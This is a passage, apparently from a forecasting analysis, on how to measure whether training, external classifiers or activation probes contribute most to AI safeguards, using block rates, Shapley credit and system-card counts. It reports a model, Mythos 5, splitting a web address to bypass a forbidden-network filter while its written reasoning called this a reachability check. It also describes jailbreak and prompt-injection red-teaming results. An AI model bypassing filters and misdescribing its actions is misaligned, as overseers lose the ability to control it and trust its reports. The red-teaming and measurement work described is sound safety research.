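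Attackers also respond to safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive cybersecurity. If such a jailbreak spread, attacks would begin to succeed and the number of blocks would fall. The number would also fall if the safeguards worked so well that attackers moved to another developer's model. A resolver who saw only the number of blocks couldn't tell whether the safeguards were failing or deterring attackers.

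Attackers can lose interest even when paid. The private part of the Fable 5 bug bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak. Anthropic then continued it with hourly pay, partly to keep participants engaged in such a difficult task.

Legitimate users leave too, which reduces the number of false positives. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and stopped some sessions mid-task. A biologist who then switches to another model no longer adds to Fable 5's fallbacks, so the rate can improve without a change to the classifier.

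### Fixed sets of harmful requests

A fixed test set avoids many of these problems. The testers know which requests are harmful, can let the model finish its answers, and can give the same requests to every new model. They can also credit training when an answer leaves out the dangerous part without saying so.

But the result depends on who writes the requests. Anthropic's system card and the paper by Sharma and colleagues each compare a model with and without classifiers:

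| Test set | Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Harmless responses | 97.09% (Mythos 5) | 96.94% (Fable 5) |
| Jailbreak attempts held out from the classifiers' training | Refusals | 14% | Over 95% |

The classifiers made no measurable difference in the first test, where the gap is smaller than the margin of error, but they provided almost all the protection in the second. The two tests used different models and covered different subjects, and Fable 5's new classifiers probably have little to do with many of the 16 policy areas. Still, someone could make training lead by choosing simple requests, or make classifiers lead by choosing jailbreaks.

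Benign test sets can mislead in the same way. With its classifiers on, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of Anthropic's benign prompts in the developer interface, while almost every real biology question triggered a block. Perhaps few of the prompts concerned biology, or the graders accepted answers from the fallback model.

Test sets also change. For the June 2026 system card, Anthropic replaced some of its prompts about violence to focus less on rhetoric and more on planning attacks. It warns that scores for older models may therefore differ from those in earlier cards. Using the same requests until 2028 would make the results comparable, but developers could tune their safeguards to those requests. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to this kind of overfitting.

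A compromise is to fix the tasks and let the attacker adapt. Anthropic built an automated red-teamer from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 and had it try to get other models to complete short cybersecurity tasks, with up to 400 turns and the ability to rewind the conversation after a block. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. This tests safeguards more realistically than a list of old jailbreaks does. However, a 2028 version would need either the same attacker, which would be outdated, or a stronger one, which would make the results hard to compare with those from 2026.

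### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes several figures on blocks, but they have different denominators:

| Figure | Population | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Added refusals from the original Constitutional Classifiers | Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| Flags from the probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow deployment | 0.05% |
| Fallbacks at Fable 5's launch | Sessions | Under 5% |
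| Hidden limits on frontier AI development | Fable 5 traffic, as an estimate | About 0.03% |
| Change in biology fallbacks in August 2026 | Anthropic's tests across its products | About −85% |

None of these figures gives the number of harmful outputs that each method stopped. The figure for Fable 5's fallbacks also combines methods that the forecast needs to separate. According to the system card's account of the bug bounty, the cybersecurity safeguards include a probe specific to each model, but the published rate doesn't show how many fallbacks depended on it. Much of the other evidence, such as GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate for cyber jailbreaks, comes from test sets rather than live traffic.

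A developer could fill the gap by having independent reviewers check random samples of its flagged requests and trained refusals, but it would need to do this during 2028. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and then deletes it in almost all cases. Nearly all the 2028 conversations would therefore be gone by the time a resolver began work in 2029.

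## Share of blocked harmful outputs: dividing the credit

Suppose a resolver has solved all these counting problems and knows which layers would have stopped each harmful request a model received in 2028. Ruth and Tom could still name different leaders. For most of these requests, more than one layer would have worked, so the resolver needs a rule for dividing the credit.

An invented example shows how much depends on that rule. A model receives 1,000 harmful requests and has three layers: safety training (T), an external classifier (C) and a probe (P). The requests fall into eight groups, according to which layers would stop them:

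| Layers that would stop the request | Requests |
|---|---|
| T, C and P | 850 |
| T and C only | 30 |
| T and P only | 10 |
| C and P only | 60 |
| T only | 10 |
| C only | 10 |
| P only | 10 |
| None | 20 |

Training alone would stop 850 + 30 + 10 + 10 = 900 requests, the classifier alone 950, and the probe alone 930. These totals add up to 2,780, but the three layers together stop only 980 requests because most requests are counted in more than one total.

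### First-catch counts

The simplest rule credits each blocked request to the first layer that stopped it. If training acts first, followed by the classifier and then the probe, training gets all 900 requests that it can stop. The classifier gets 70, made up of 60 that the probe could also stop and 10 that only the classifier could. The probe gets the last 10. If the order is reversed, the probe gets 930, the classifier gets 40 (30 that training could also stop and 10 that only the classifier could), and training gets 10.

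| Order | Training | Classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, C, P | 900 | 70 | 10 |
| T, P, C | 900 | 10 | 70 |
| C, T, P | 20 | 950 | 10 |
| C, P, T | 10 | 950 | 20 |
| P, T, C | 40 | 10 | 930 |
| P, C, T | 10 | 40 | 930 |

The first layer always gets more than 90% of the credit, so a developer could move a method from last place to a large lead by reordering the layers, even though the same 20 requests would still get through.

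Real stacks don't always apply safeguards in one order, either. If an external classifier checks both the prompt and the answer, a prompt that looks harmful by itself triggers it before training can produce a refusal. When the prompt looks innocent, the model may refuse first. A detector that reads the answer then has nothing to flag, because the refusal is harmless text, and the log doesn't record whether the detector would have stopped a harmful answer. A developer would have to run the detectors on answers from a helpful-only version of the model to fill in the table of eight groups.

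### Leave-one-out effects

Another rule credits each layer with the number of additional harmful outputs that would get through if the developer removed only that layer. Removing training would let through the 10 requests that only training stops. The classifier and the probe also each stop 10 requests that no other layer stops, so all three layers have a leave-one-out effect of 10 and none leads.

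Leave-one-out is the most literal reading of how much safety "depends on" a method, but it assigns no credit for 950 of the 980 blocks, because at least two layers would stop each of those requests. Adding backup therefore makes each layer seem less important. If a developer duplicated every layer, all the leave-one-out effects would fall to zero, although the stack would be just as safe.

The separate effects also don't sum to the combined effect. Removing the classifier alone lets 10 more requests through, and so does removing the probe alone, but removing both lets 80 more through, because 60 requests would be stopped by either one and by nothing else. A resolver can't determine how much each contributes from an experiment that switches off both at once.

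Leave-one-out effects also need a lot of data. Even in a sample of 1,000 harmful requests, the comparison depends on only three groups of 10, and one group would have to exceed another by about 9 before the gap was clearly more than chance.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value avoids the choice of order by averaging over all of them. It is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. For layer $i$ it is

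$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ layers, $S$ is any group of layers that doesn't include layer $i$, and $v(S)$ is the number of requests the group stops. The term in square brackets is the number of extra requests stopped when $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the layers in $S$ come before $i$. With three layers, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each $S$ with one layer, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both other layers.

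In the example, any two layers together stop 970 requests. For training, the formula gives

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{3}(900) + \tfrac{1}{6}(970-950) + \tfrac{1}{6}(970-930) + \tfrac{1}{3}(980-970) \approx 313$$

Averaging the training column in the table of six orders gives the same number. When each layer either stops a request or doesn't, there is also a shortcut, which is to split the credit for each request equally among the layers that would stop it:

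$$\phi_T = \tfrac{850}{3} + \tfrac{30}{2} + \tfrac{10}{2} + 10 \approx 313$$

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{850}{3} + \tfrac{30}{2} + \tfrac{60}{2} + 10 \approx 338$$

$$\phi_P = \tfrac{850}{3} + \tfrac{10}{2} + \tfrac{60}{2} + 10 \approx 328$$

The exact values add up to 980, so every block is credited once. The classifier gets 34.5% of the credit, the probe 33.5% and training 32.0%. The classifier leads if the rule requires only the largest share, but no method leads if it requires a majority or a ten-point margin.

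Ruth could object that the six orders shouldn't be weighted equally, because developers do the safety training before they fit a probe to the model's activations. If we count only the two orders that start with training, training averages 900 and the other layers 40 each. Tom could reply that the order in which the layers were built has little bearing on what protects users once everything is running. Both positions are reasonable, and the gap between 32% and 92% is far larger than any likely counting error.

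The credit each method gets also depends on how the resolver groups the layers. Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of the classifier and the resolver counts it as a fourth layer. The stack stops no more requests than before, but the 850 requests that every layer would stop are now split four ways, with two of the four parts going to classifiers. The classifiers' combined credit rises from 338 to 495, which is 50.5% of the total and enough for a majority. Treating each method as one player, however many components it has, prevents this.

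Collecting the data is a harder problem. Three layers have eight on-off combinations to test, and the four that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 would have 16. Recording each layer's result separately for each request would make most of those tests unnecessary, but only if the layers don't affect one another.

### Correlated failures

All three rules depend on how often the layers fail on the same requests. In the example, training misses 100 requests, the classifier 50 and the probe 70. If those failures were unrelated, the number that got past all three would average

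$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.07 = 0.35$$

The actual number of harmful outputs is 20, which is 57 times the 0.35 expected if the layers' failures were unrelated. With unrelated failures, removing training would multiply the number by ten, from 0.35 to 3.5. In the example, removing it raises the number by only half, from 20 to 30, because many of the requests that get past the detectors also get past the training.

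Some pairs of layers can have more strongly correlated failures than others. In the example, the classifier and the probe both miss 30 requests, compared with an expected 3.5 if their failures were unrelated. Training and the probe also both miss 30, compared with an expected 7. Real data on these overlaps would help a developer decide which layer to add next. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe ranks attacks differently from an external classifier, which is relevant, but a correlation between rankings doesn't give the number of attacks that both detectors miss at the thresholds a product uses.

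*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures overlap more directly. After each of Claude's responses, the paper's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

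Self-assessment misses 22 of every 100 conversations that the classifier flags, but only 6 of every 100 high-priority ones, so the two detectors overlap more on serious cases. If the same pattern held for layers that block answers, a method's leave-one-out effect would look larger when a resolver included minor violations than when the resolver counted only grave ones.

But the 78% doesn't measure how many harmful conversations self-assessment catches that the classifier misses. That number isn't zero in practice, since Zhang and colleagues say self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. They have also used it to improve their other classifiers. Self-assessment comes after the response, so it would get no credit for blocking that response, and the classifiers it helped improve would get the credit for any later blocks it made possible.

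Self-assessment could still help a resolver because it records whether Claude refused. Anthropic could use those records to estimate how many flagged requests Claude's training stopped, information that an ordinary log of classifier blocks doesn't contain.

### Joint scores

The example assumes that each layer gives its own yes or no. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe and the classifier produce one combined score for every exchange that the probe escalates, so a block has no single author. With a threshold of 0, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −1 lead to a block that the classifier alone would not have made:

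$$0.55 \times 2 + 0.45 \times (-1) = 0.65$$

Splitting the credit in proportion to the two terms would give the probe 169% and the classifier −69%. Giving the probe all of it is more sensible, but still ignores that the probe can't block anything until the classifier has supplied a score.

For other blocks, whether both detectors were needed depends on how removing one is defined. If the threshold is 1 and both logits are 1.5, the combined logit is 1.5 and the system blocks. If removing the classifier drops its term, only the probe's term is left, 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.825, which is too low to block. If the probe takes over the full weight, the logit is still 1.5 and the block stands. The same applies to removing the probe. Leave-one-out accounting therefore gives two credits for one block under the first definition, because both detectors were necessary, and none under the second, because neither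 was. The Shapley value gives each detector half a credit either way.

The probe's leave-one-out effect could be anything from a small fraction of the blocks to all of them, because the probe decides which exchanges reach the classifier. If Anthropic deleted the probe and changed nothing else, no exchange would reach the classifier and the system would block nothing, so the probe would get credit for every block. If Anthropic instead sent all traffic to the classifier, most of the blocks would probably remain, since the classifier did slightly better than the probe when Cunningham and colleagues tested them separately.

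A similar design is now used outside shadow deployment, in a public product. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 has a cascade for cybersecurity in which the classifier decides whether to block "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". The probe and classifier therefore decide jointly in one of the areas where forecasters would most want separate counts.

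Credit is easier to assign in the cascade from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where either the probe or the language model decides each case alone and a developer could log which one did. But this is a first-catch count, so if the developer raised the score at which the probe blocks alone, credit for some blocks would move from the probe to the language model, even if the cascade still stopped exactly the same requests.

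### Evidence from removing layers

Developers sometimes test a model with a layer missing. These tests give information about what each layer adds, but they measure different things.

Comparing a model with and without safety training shows what the training does without a detector. Anthropic gives some external testers versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and the September card reports a similar comparison from its own test of influence campaigns. Researchers told the model to run a deceptive campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. The version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced harmlessness training had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to suppress votes and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The fully trained version refused to take part, so training was enough by itself on this task.

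In a test of malicious requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of them with the product's usual instructions but none of the extra safeguards. That is about the same fraction as training stops in the invented example. Anthropic ran each of the 61 prompts ten times. The test didn't include a determined attacker who rewrites a request after every refusal.

Comparing Fable with Mythos shows what happens when the classifiers are removed but the training is kept. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 trials. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests and passed the work to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than that older model. Training didn't prevent the Mythos exploits, but a capability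 test doesn't measure how often a model would refuse a criminal.

The comparison has a more basic limitation for the 2028 forecast because the cyber safeguards consist of a probe and a classifier that decide together, and removing both measures only their combined effect. It can show that detectors matter more than training for this kind of request, but not whether internals matter more than external classifiers. The comparison will remain available for a while, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards.

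The cleanest removal of a method based on internals concerns prompt injection. Gray Swan, the security-testing company, ran two automated attackers against Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports the results with and without probes that check incoming content for injected instructions. The figures below are for models that reason before they answer:

| Model and attacker | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, without probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
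|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 5, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, earlier attacker | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

The probes clearly help, but their measured contribution varies widely with the attacker, the unit counted and the model. On Opus 5, they prevented success in about 2 of every 100 attempts by the earlier attacker and 73 of every 100 by the stronger one. Counted by scenario, however, they did better against the earlier attacker. They protected 16 of the 40 scenarios from it and none from the stronger one, which succeeded at least once in 200 tries in every scenario. Against the stronger attacker, the probes also cut successful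 attempts by 80% on Opus 5 but only 19% on Sonnet 5, so a resolver couldn't apply one figure to every model, even for the same kind of probe.

A layer can also make attacks more likely to succeed. In the test with the earlier attacker, the cyber classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and again no attack on them succeeded. Anthropic attributes almost all of Fable 5.1's weakness in these tests to the fallback to Opus 4.8.

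The classifier chose which requests went to Opus 4.8, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty, and a fixed set of older attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models (0.06% and 0.07%). But if Anthropic is right, the classifier made a negative contribution to protection against prompt injection while it blocked cyber misuse. A negative contribution can push the other layers' combined share above 100%: if three layers contributed 60, 50 and −10 blocks to a total of 100, the first two would together get 110% of the credit.

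For universal jailbreaks, the available evidence suggests that classifiers deserve more of the credit than safety training. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare guarded different Claude models. The researchers don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier work by Sharma and colleagues had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its classifier. If so, replacing the guarded model, along with its safety training, makes little difference to an expert attacker.

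This is compatible with the 90.3% refusal rate in Claude Code. If training stops nine in ten attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries once has a 10% chance of getting past it, and someone who tries 20 different approaches has an 88% chance of getting past it at least once. So training could stop most harmful requests while the detectors stop most of the people who are serious about causing harm. The remark also doesn't show what would happen without safety training, since both models had plenty of it. In the final version of the system, "the classifier" includes a probe, so Tom could claim part of the credit for internals.

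### Attackers who adapt and layers that compensate

Removal tests usually hold the attacks constant, but attackers would notice if a layer disappeared. In the invented example, removing training lets through 10 more requests out of 1,000, all of which both detectors miss. If attackers worked out what kind of request both detectors miss and sent it 30 times as often, 300 would get through. The leave-one-out effect of 10 would then be a thirtieth of what the training had been preventing.

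The skill of the attackers matters for the same reason. In the bug bounty for the cascade of two external classifiers, nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. An estimate based on the bounty alone would therefore have overstated what the classifiers contributed.

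Removing a layer to measure its contribution is also misleading when developers have set one layer up to suit another. The probe in Anthropic's cascade can be oversensitive because the classifier clears nearly everything the probe escalates. If Anthropic removed the classifier and let the probe block at the same threshold, the system would refuse about 110 times as much traffic (5.5% instead of 0.05%). No company would sell that product, although a resolver wants exactly this experiment, in which one layer is removed and everything else stays the same. A company would raise the threshold, and the probe would then miss attacks that it now catches.

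Developers also repair whichever layer is quickest to change. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity classifier Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 blocks the jailbreak that had led to the US export controls "in over 99% of cases". A removal test on that jailbreak would now give the classifier a lot of credit. If Anthropic had instead retrained the model to refuse, training would have received that credit. OpenAI's update to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's first test shifted credit towards training.

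Sometimes a layer outside all three methods compensates. Anthropic (2026) relied largely on the claude.ai system prompt to offset Fable 5's weaker responses about suicide and self-harm while it worked on a training fix for later models. Its broader test of single harmful requests shows how such a prompt can hide a change in the model. Without a system prompt, the rate of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. On claude.ai, with the prompt, the rates were 99.54% and 99.53%. The prompt's leave-one-out effect therefore nearly doubled, from 2.6 percentage points to 4.9.

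## Prominence in system cards

A resolver can't divide the credit for blocked requests without data that only the developer has. The third candidate metric is how prominent each method is in system cards, which are public, so anyone can measure it without the developer's help. But the result depends heavily on what the resolver counts, and developers often have reasons to write at length about a method besides how much their products rely on it.

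### How to run a content count

The resolver first fixes the list of documents and the version of each. For example, Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* draws on eight named cards and reports by four companies, and uses the companies' wider safety frameworks only to explain their vocabulary.

Versions matter because developers revise system cards after publication. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it on June 11 and June 25. The second revision changed the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. A third party's copy still has the June 11 text, so two people could code the summary correctly from different copies and record different risk levels. The PDF on Anthropic's site is the better source, although its change log describes the old text without reproducing it.

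The next choice is the unit for measuring prominence. Mentions are easy to count by computer, but a passing reference counts as much as a full description. Page counts measure length, which also depends on charts and layout. A method's place in the summary reflects what the developer wants most readers to know. A method's role in the risk argument is whether the developer cites it as a reason a risk is acceptable. This takes the most judgment to code but is closest to what the forecast is about. Samadi's test of a serious card is similar in that an outsider should be able to follow the argument from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk.

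The resolver then writes a codebook, a set of rules for assigning passages to methods. A scheme borrowed from existing work can put different methods under one code. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, sorts controls into layers that act on training data, on learning and on the deployed system. Its learning layer includes changes to both weights and internal representations, so preference training and activation steering could get the same code. The rule based on what a method changes or reads would give them different codes.

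A codebook should also require page references. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), raters compared how much detail seven companies gave about their tests for dangerous capabilities. For Claude 4 Opus's biological and chemical tests, they recorded "high level of detail" and cited pages 88–103, so anyone who disagrees can check those pages.

Finally, two people code the same passages independently and report how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one code is much more common than the others, so analysts often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

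$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of codes at random. Suppose each coder labels 80% of 200 passages as evaluation, 15% as live safeguards and 5% as training. They would agree on 66.5% by chance. If they agree on 85%, kappa is 0.55, well below the 0.8 that many analysts look for. They also disagree on 30 passages, three times as many as the 10 that each assigned to training, so training's share could depend heavily on how those disagreements are resolved.

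### The Fable 5 card

According to Goldman, the original Fable 5 card was 319 pages long. In the June 25 version, the section on model internals starts on page 161 and the next starts on page 181, so internals get about 20 pages, or 6% of the card. Post-training gets one sentence, on page 12, about aligning the model with Claude's constitution. Tom could cite this as proof that internals have overtaken training.

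But those 20 pages cover research on the model before release. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, looking for signs of dishonesty, cheating and other problems. It then examined suspicious transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In one test where direct internet access was forbidden, Mythos 5 split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. In its written reasoning, the model described this as a check on whether the network was reachable, while the tool's output described a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. The research provides useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't stop harmful answers from reaching Fable 5 users.

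The card's steering experiments (pages 176–178 and 190–194) are even less like a safeguard. Researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being graded or tested to see whether its behaviour would change. Suppressing one of these representations made the model behave worse in Anthropic's audits, an effect that is informative in an experiment but that no developer would want in a product.

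The card does describe a live safeguard that uses internals, the probe that screens Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse. The description takes two sentences on pages 57–58. A better codebook would therefore give each passage a second code for its function: training, live safeguard or evaluation. Recounting the card this way gives a very different result:

| Function | Pages | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
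| Describes post-training | 12 | One sentence |
| Describes live classifiers | 13–14, 57–58 | Two pages |
| Describes a live probe | 57–58 | Two sentences |
| Evaluates the live cyber safeguards | 65–69 | Under five pages |
| Evaluates the model by reading or steering its internals | 161–180, most of 181–194 | Over 30 pages |

Among live safeguards, external classifiers now have the most text, and the probe has barely more than training. This count is better, but it still undercounts training, which can't be a live safeguard. The evidence that training works is in the evaluations. Chapter 4 (pages 70–86) mainly covers how Mythos 5 responds to harmful requests without deployment safeguards, and most of the alignment assessment (pages 98–216) also concerns the trained model's own behaviour. If coders credit each evaluation to whatever it tests, training gets more than 100 pages. That total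 includes the 20 pages on internals, because Anthropic used internals there as a tool to examine a trained model.

The codebook also needs a rule for evaluations that influence training. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its probes had revealed, but never used probe scores directly as a training signal. Ruth might code that passage as evaluation and Tom as training that depends on internals. A simple rule would be to code such passages as evaluation unless the score enters the training reward.

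Other units give other leaders:

| What the resolver counts | What the Fable 5 card contains | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pages under one heading | 20 pages on internals, one sentence on post-training | Internals |
| Live safeguards in the executive summary | Two references to classifiers, none to a probe | External classifiers |
| Safeguards cited against known chemical and biological weapons | Real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and security measures, but not trained refusals | External classifiers |
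| Safeguards cited against cyber misuse | A probe and a classifier that decide together | Shared |
| Reasons cited for very low alignment risk | The model's likely lack of harmful tendencies and limits on its use, both "moderate" factors, and monitoring, a "weak" one | Training, tied with limits on use |

The last three rows are the most relevant to the forecast because they cover the reasons Anthropic gives for releasing the model. Coders still have to interpret these reasons. Anthropic cites its alignment assessment as evidence that the model will probably behave well, and the coder has to infer that training produced that behaviour.

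### Changes between two Anthropic cards

Comparing one developer's cards over time seems safer than comparing developers, but it has problems too. In Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that only selected partners could use, the section on internals takes up 32 of about 245 pages. In the card from two months later, the corresponding section takes up 20 of 319 pages. By this measure, the share for internals fell from 13% to 6%.

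Most of the fall came from moving material. The April section included research on whether the model knew it was being tested. In June, Anthropic put that research in a new section on the reliability of its assessment, which mostly used the same methods. Adding those 14 pages back brings the June total to 34, slightly more than in April. The share would still have fallen, to 11%, partly because the chapter on capabilities grew from 15 pages to 56. Reporting more benchmark results can therefore make every safety method look less prominent.

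The sentence on post-training is almost the same in both cards. A resolver could not have told from it whether Anthropic had replaced most of its preference training between the two cards.

### House style at OpenAI and Google

The other large developers organise their documents so differently that their page counts aren't comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, as a web page without fixed page numbers, so a resolver would have to count words. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the alignment section's discussion of limitations, which increased the word count for evaluation although the revision didn't concern a new safeguard.

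OpenAI also describes its safety work outside the card. *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption in a single sentence, which gives training and classifiers equal space. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra concentrates on results, such as Astra responding more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real traffic and red-teamers. A resolver who includes these companion pages may identify a different leading method than one who reads only the card.

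Some cards hardly describe safeguards because earlier ones already did. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduces GPT-5.2, describes the approach to mitigations as "largely the same" as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards and refers readers to them. A resolver who counts only the new card would miss safeguards that the product still has, but one who also counts the older cards would count the same pages again with every release.

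Google divides the material differently, between model cards and separate safety reports. On its *Model cards* page, Google DeepMind describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated October 13, 2026. According to Google DeepMind, the cards summarise the safety reports, which contain the full evaluation results and mitigation plans. A resolver who reads only Argon's card would be comparing a summary with Anthropic's full document. Argon's safety report has a heading for training and another for safeguards during use, so counting headings would produce a tie.

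Even the separate reports may have a narrower scope than a system card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Such a report could give little space to training against everyday harms, even if that training matters a great deal to users.

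The amount of detail also varies within a company. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google planned to publish a more complete safety report only "once per model family", after critics called its Gemini 2.5 Pro card meagre. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. A question that requires a card for every new model could easily end up without enough data.

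Adding up the pages on each method across companies lets the longest system card determine which method ranks first. Giving each company equal weight would fix this, but it would not correct for one company describing its training in a system card and another in a blog post.

A developer's house style matters less when the resolver asks only whether the developer describes a method as a live safeguard. Anthropic describes its cyber probe this way, and OpenAI does the same for its activation classifiers. Google has confirmed in a research paper that it runs probes in public versions of Gemini, so the answer for Google may depend on whether papers count. These yes-or-no answers show whether a developer has adopted a method, but they don't show which method leads.

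### The safeguard Anthropic withdrew

The version of a system card can matter a lot, as Fable 5's hidden limits on help with frontier AI development show. The blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording. On June 9, the card listed prompt changes, steering vectors and light fine-tuning as possible ways to weaken Fable 5's answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

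Objections began within hours. Goldman quoted Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access to cutting-edge models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. By the afternoon of June 10, Anthropic had told Goldman it would make the safeguard visible and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

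*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had chosen a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic also said that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week.

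Since June 11, the card's section on new safeguards has described a classifier that triggers a fallback, and no longer has the list of methods that included steering vectors. The change log mentions an earlier version of the safeguard but doesn't name those methods. The only other substantial reference to the earlier version is on page 250, in a chapter on the model's welfare, where Anthropic says that it "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

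A forecast question on steering could therefore have resolved differently within two days:

| Question | Card read on June 10 | Card read on June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the current card list steering vectors as a method for a live safeguard? | Yes | No |
| Has any version of the card listed them? | Yes | Yes, but the resolver needs an old copy or a quotation |
| Did Anthropic steer Fable 5's activations for users? | Unclear | Unclear |

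The third question remains unclear because the original list joined three methods with "or". The phrase "runtime modification" doesn't clarify it either, since a developer can also change a prompt or switch to fine-tuned weights while a product runs.

Whatever the method, users had it for about three days at most, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12. A question that required a method to lead for four quarters would exclude such a short episode, but the answer to a question about the first use of steering in a commercial product would depend entirely on it.

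### Keyword traps

A keyword search for "steering" would not have solved the problem, because developers also use the word for methods other than activation steering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* uses "response steering" for adjusting how Claude responds in real time, for example by adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects likely spam or malware. Adding instructions edits the prompt, not the model's activations. Google (2026) also uses "steering" when describing safety filters and conditional system instructions, which it calls "out-of-model mitigations".

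The Fable 5 card alone has several meanings:

| Where the word appears | What it refers to | Live safeguard based on internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Page 70 | A simulated user who tries to steer a conversation towards harm | No |
| Page 161 | A system prompt that makes overeager behaviour less likely in a test | No |
| Pages 176–178 and 190–194 | Vectors that suppress internal representations in experiments | No |
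| Original section on new safeguards, June 9 | Vectors that could limit help with frontier AI development | Possibly |

A search of the current PDF would find every use except the last, which is the only one that could count as evidence that steering protects a product. The reference to "prompt-based steering" is on the page where the section on internals begins, so a coder who relies on nearby headings could easily misclassify it.

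"Probe" is just as unreliable a search term. In the Fable 5 card, experts "probed the model" for dangerous knowledge, some evaluations "probe gray-area edge cases", and researchers use emotion probes to study the model's welfare. None of these is a live safeguard. OpenAI's activation classifiers do run in a product, but a search for "probe" would miss them, and a search for "classifier" would probably group them with external classifiers.

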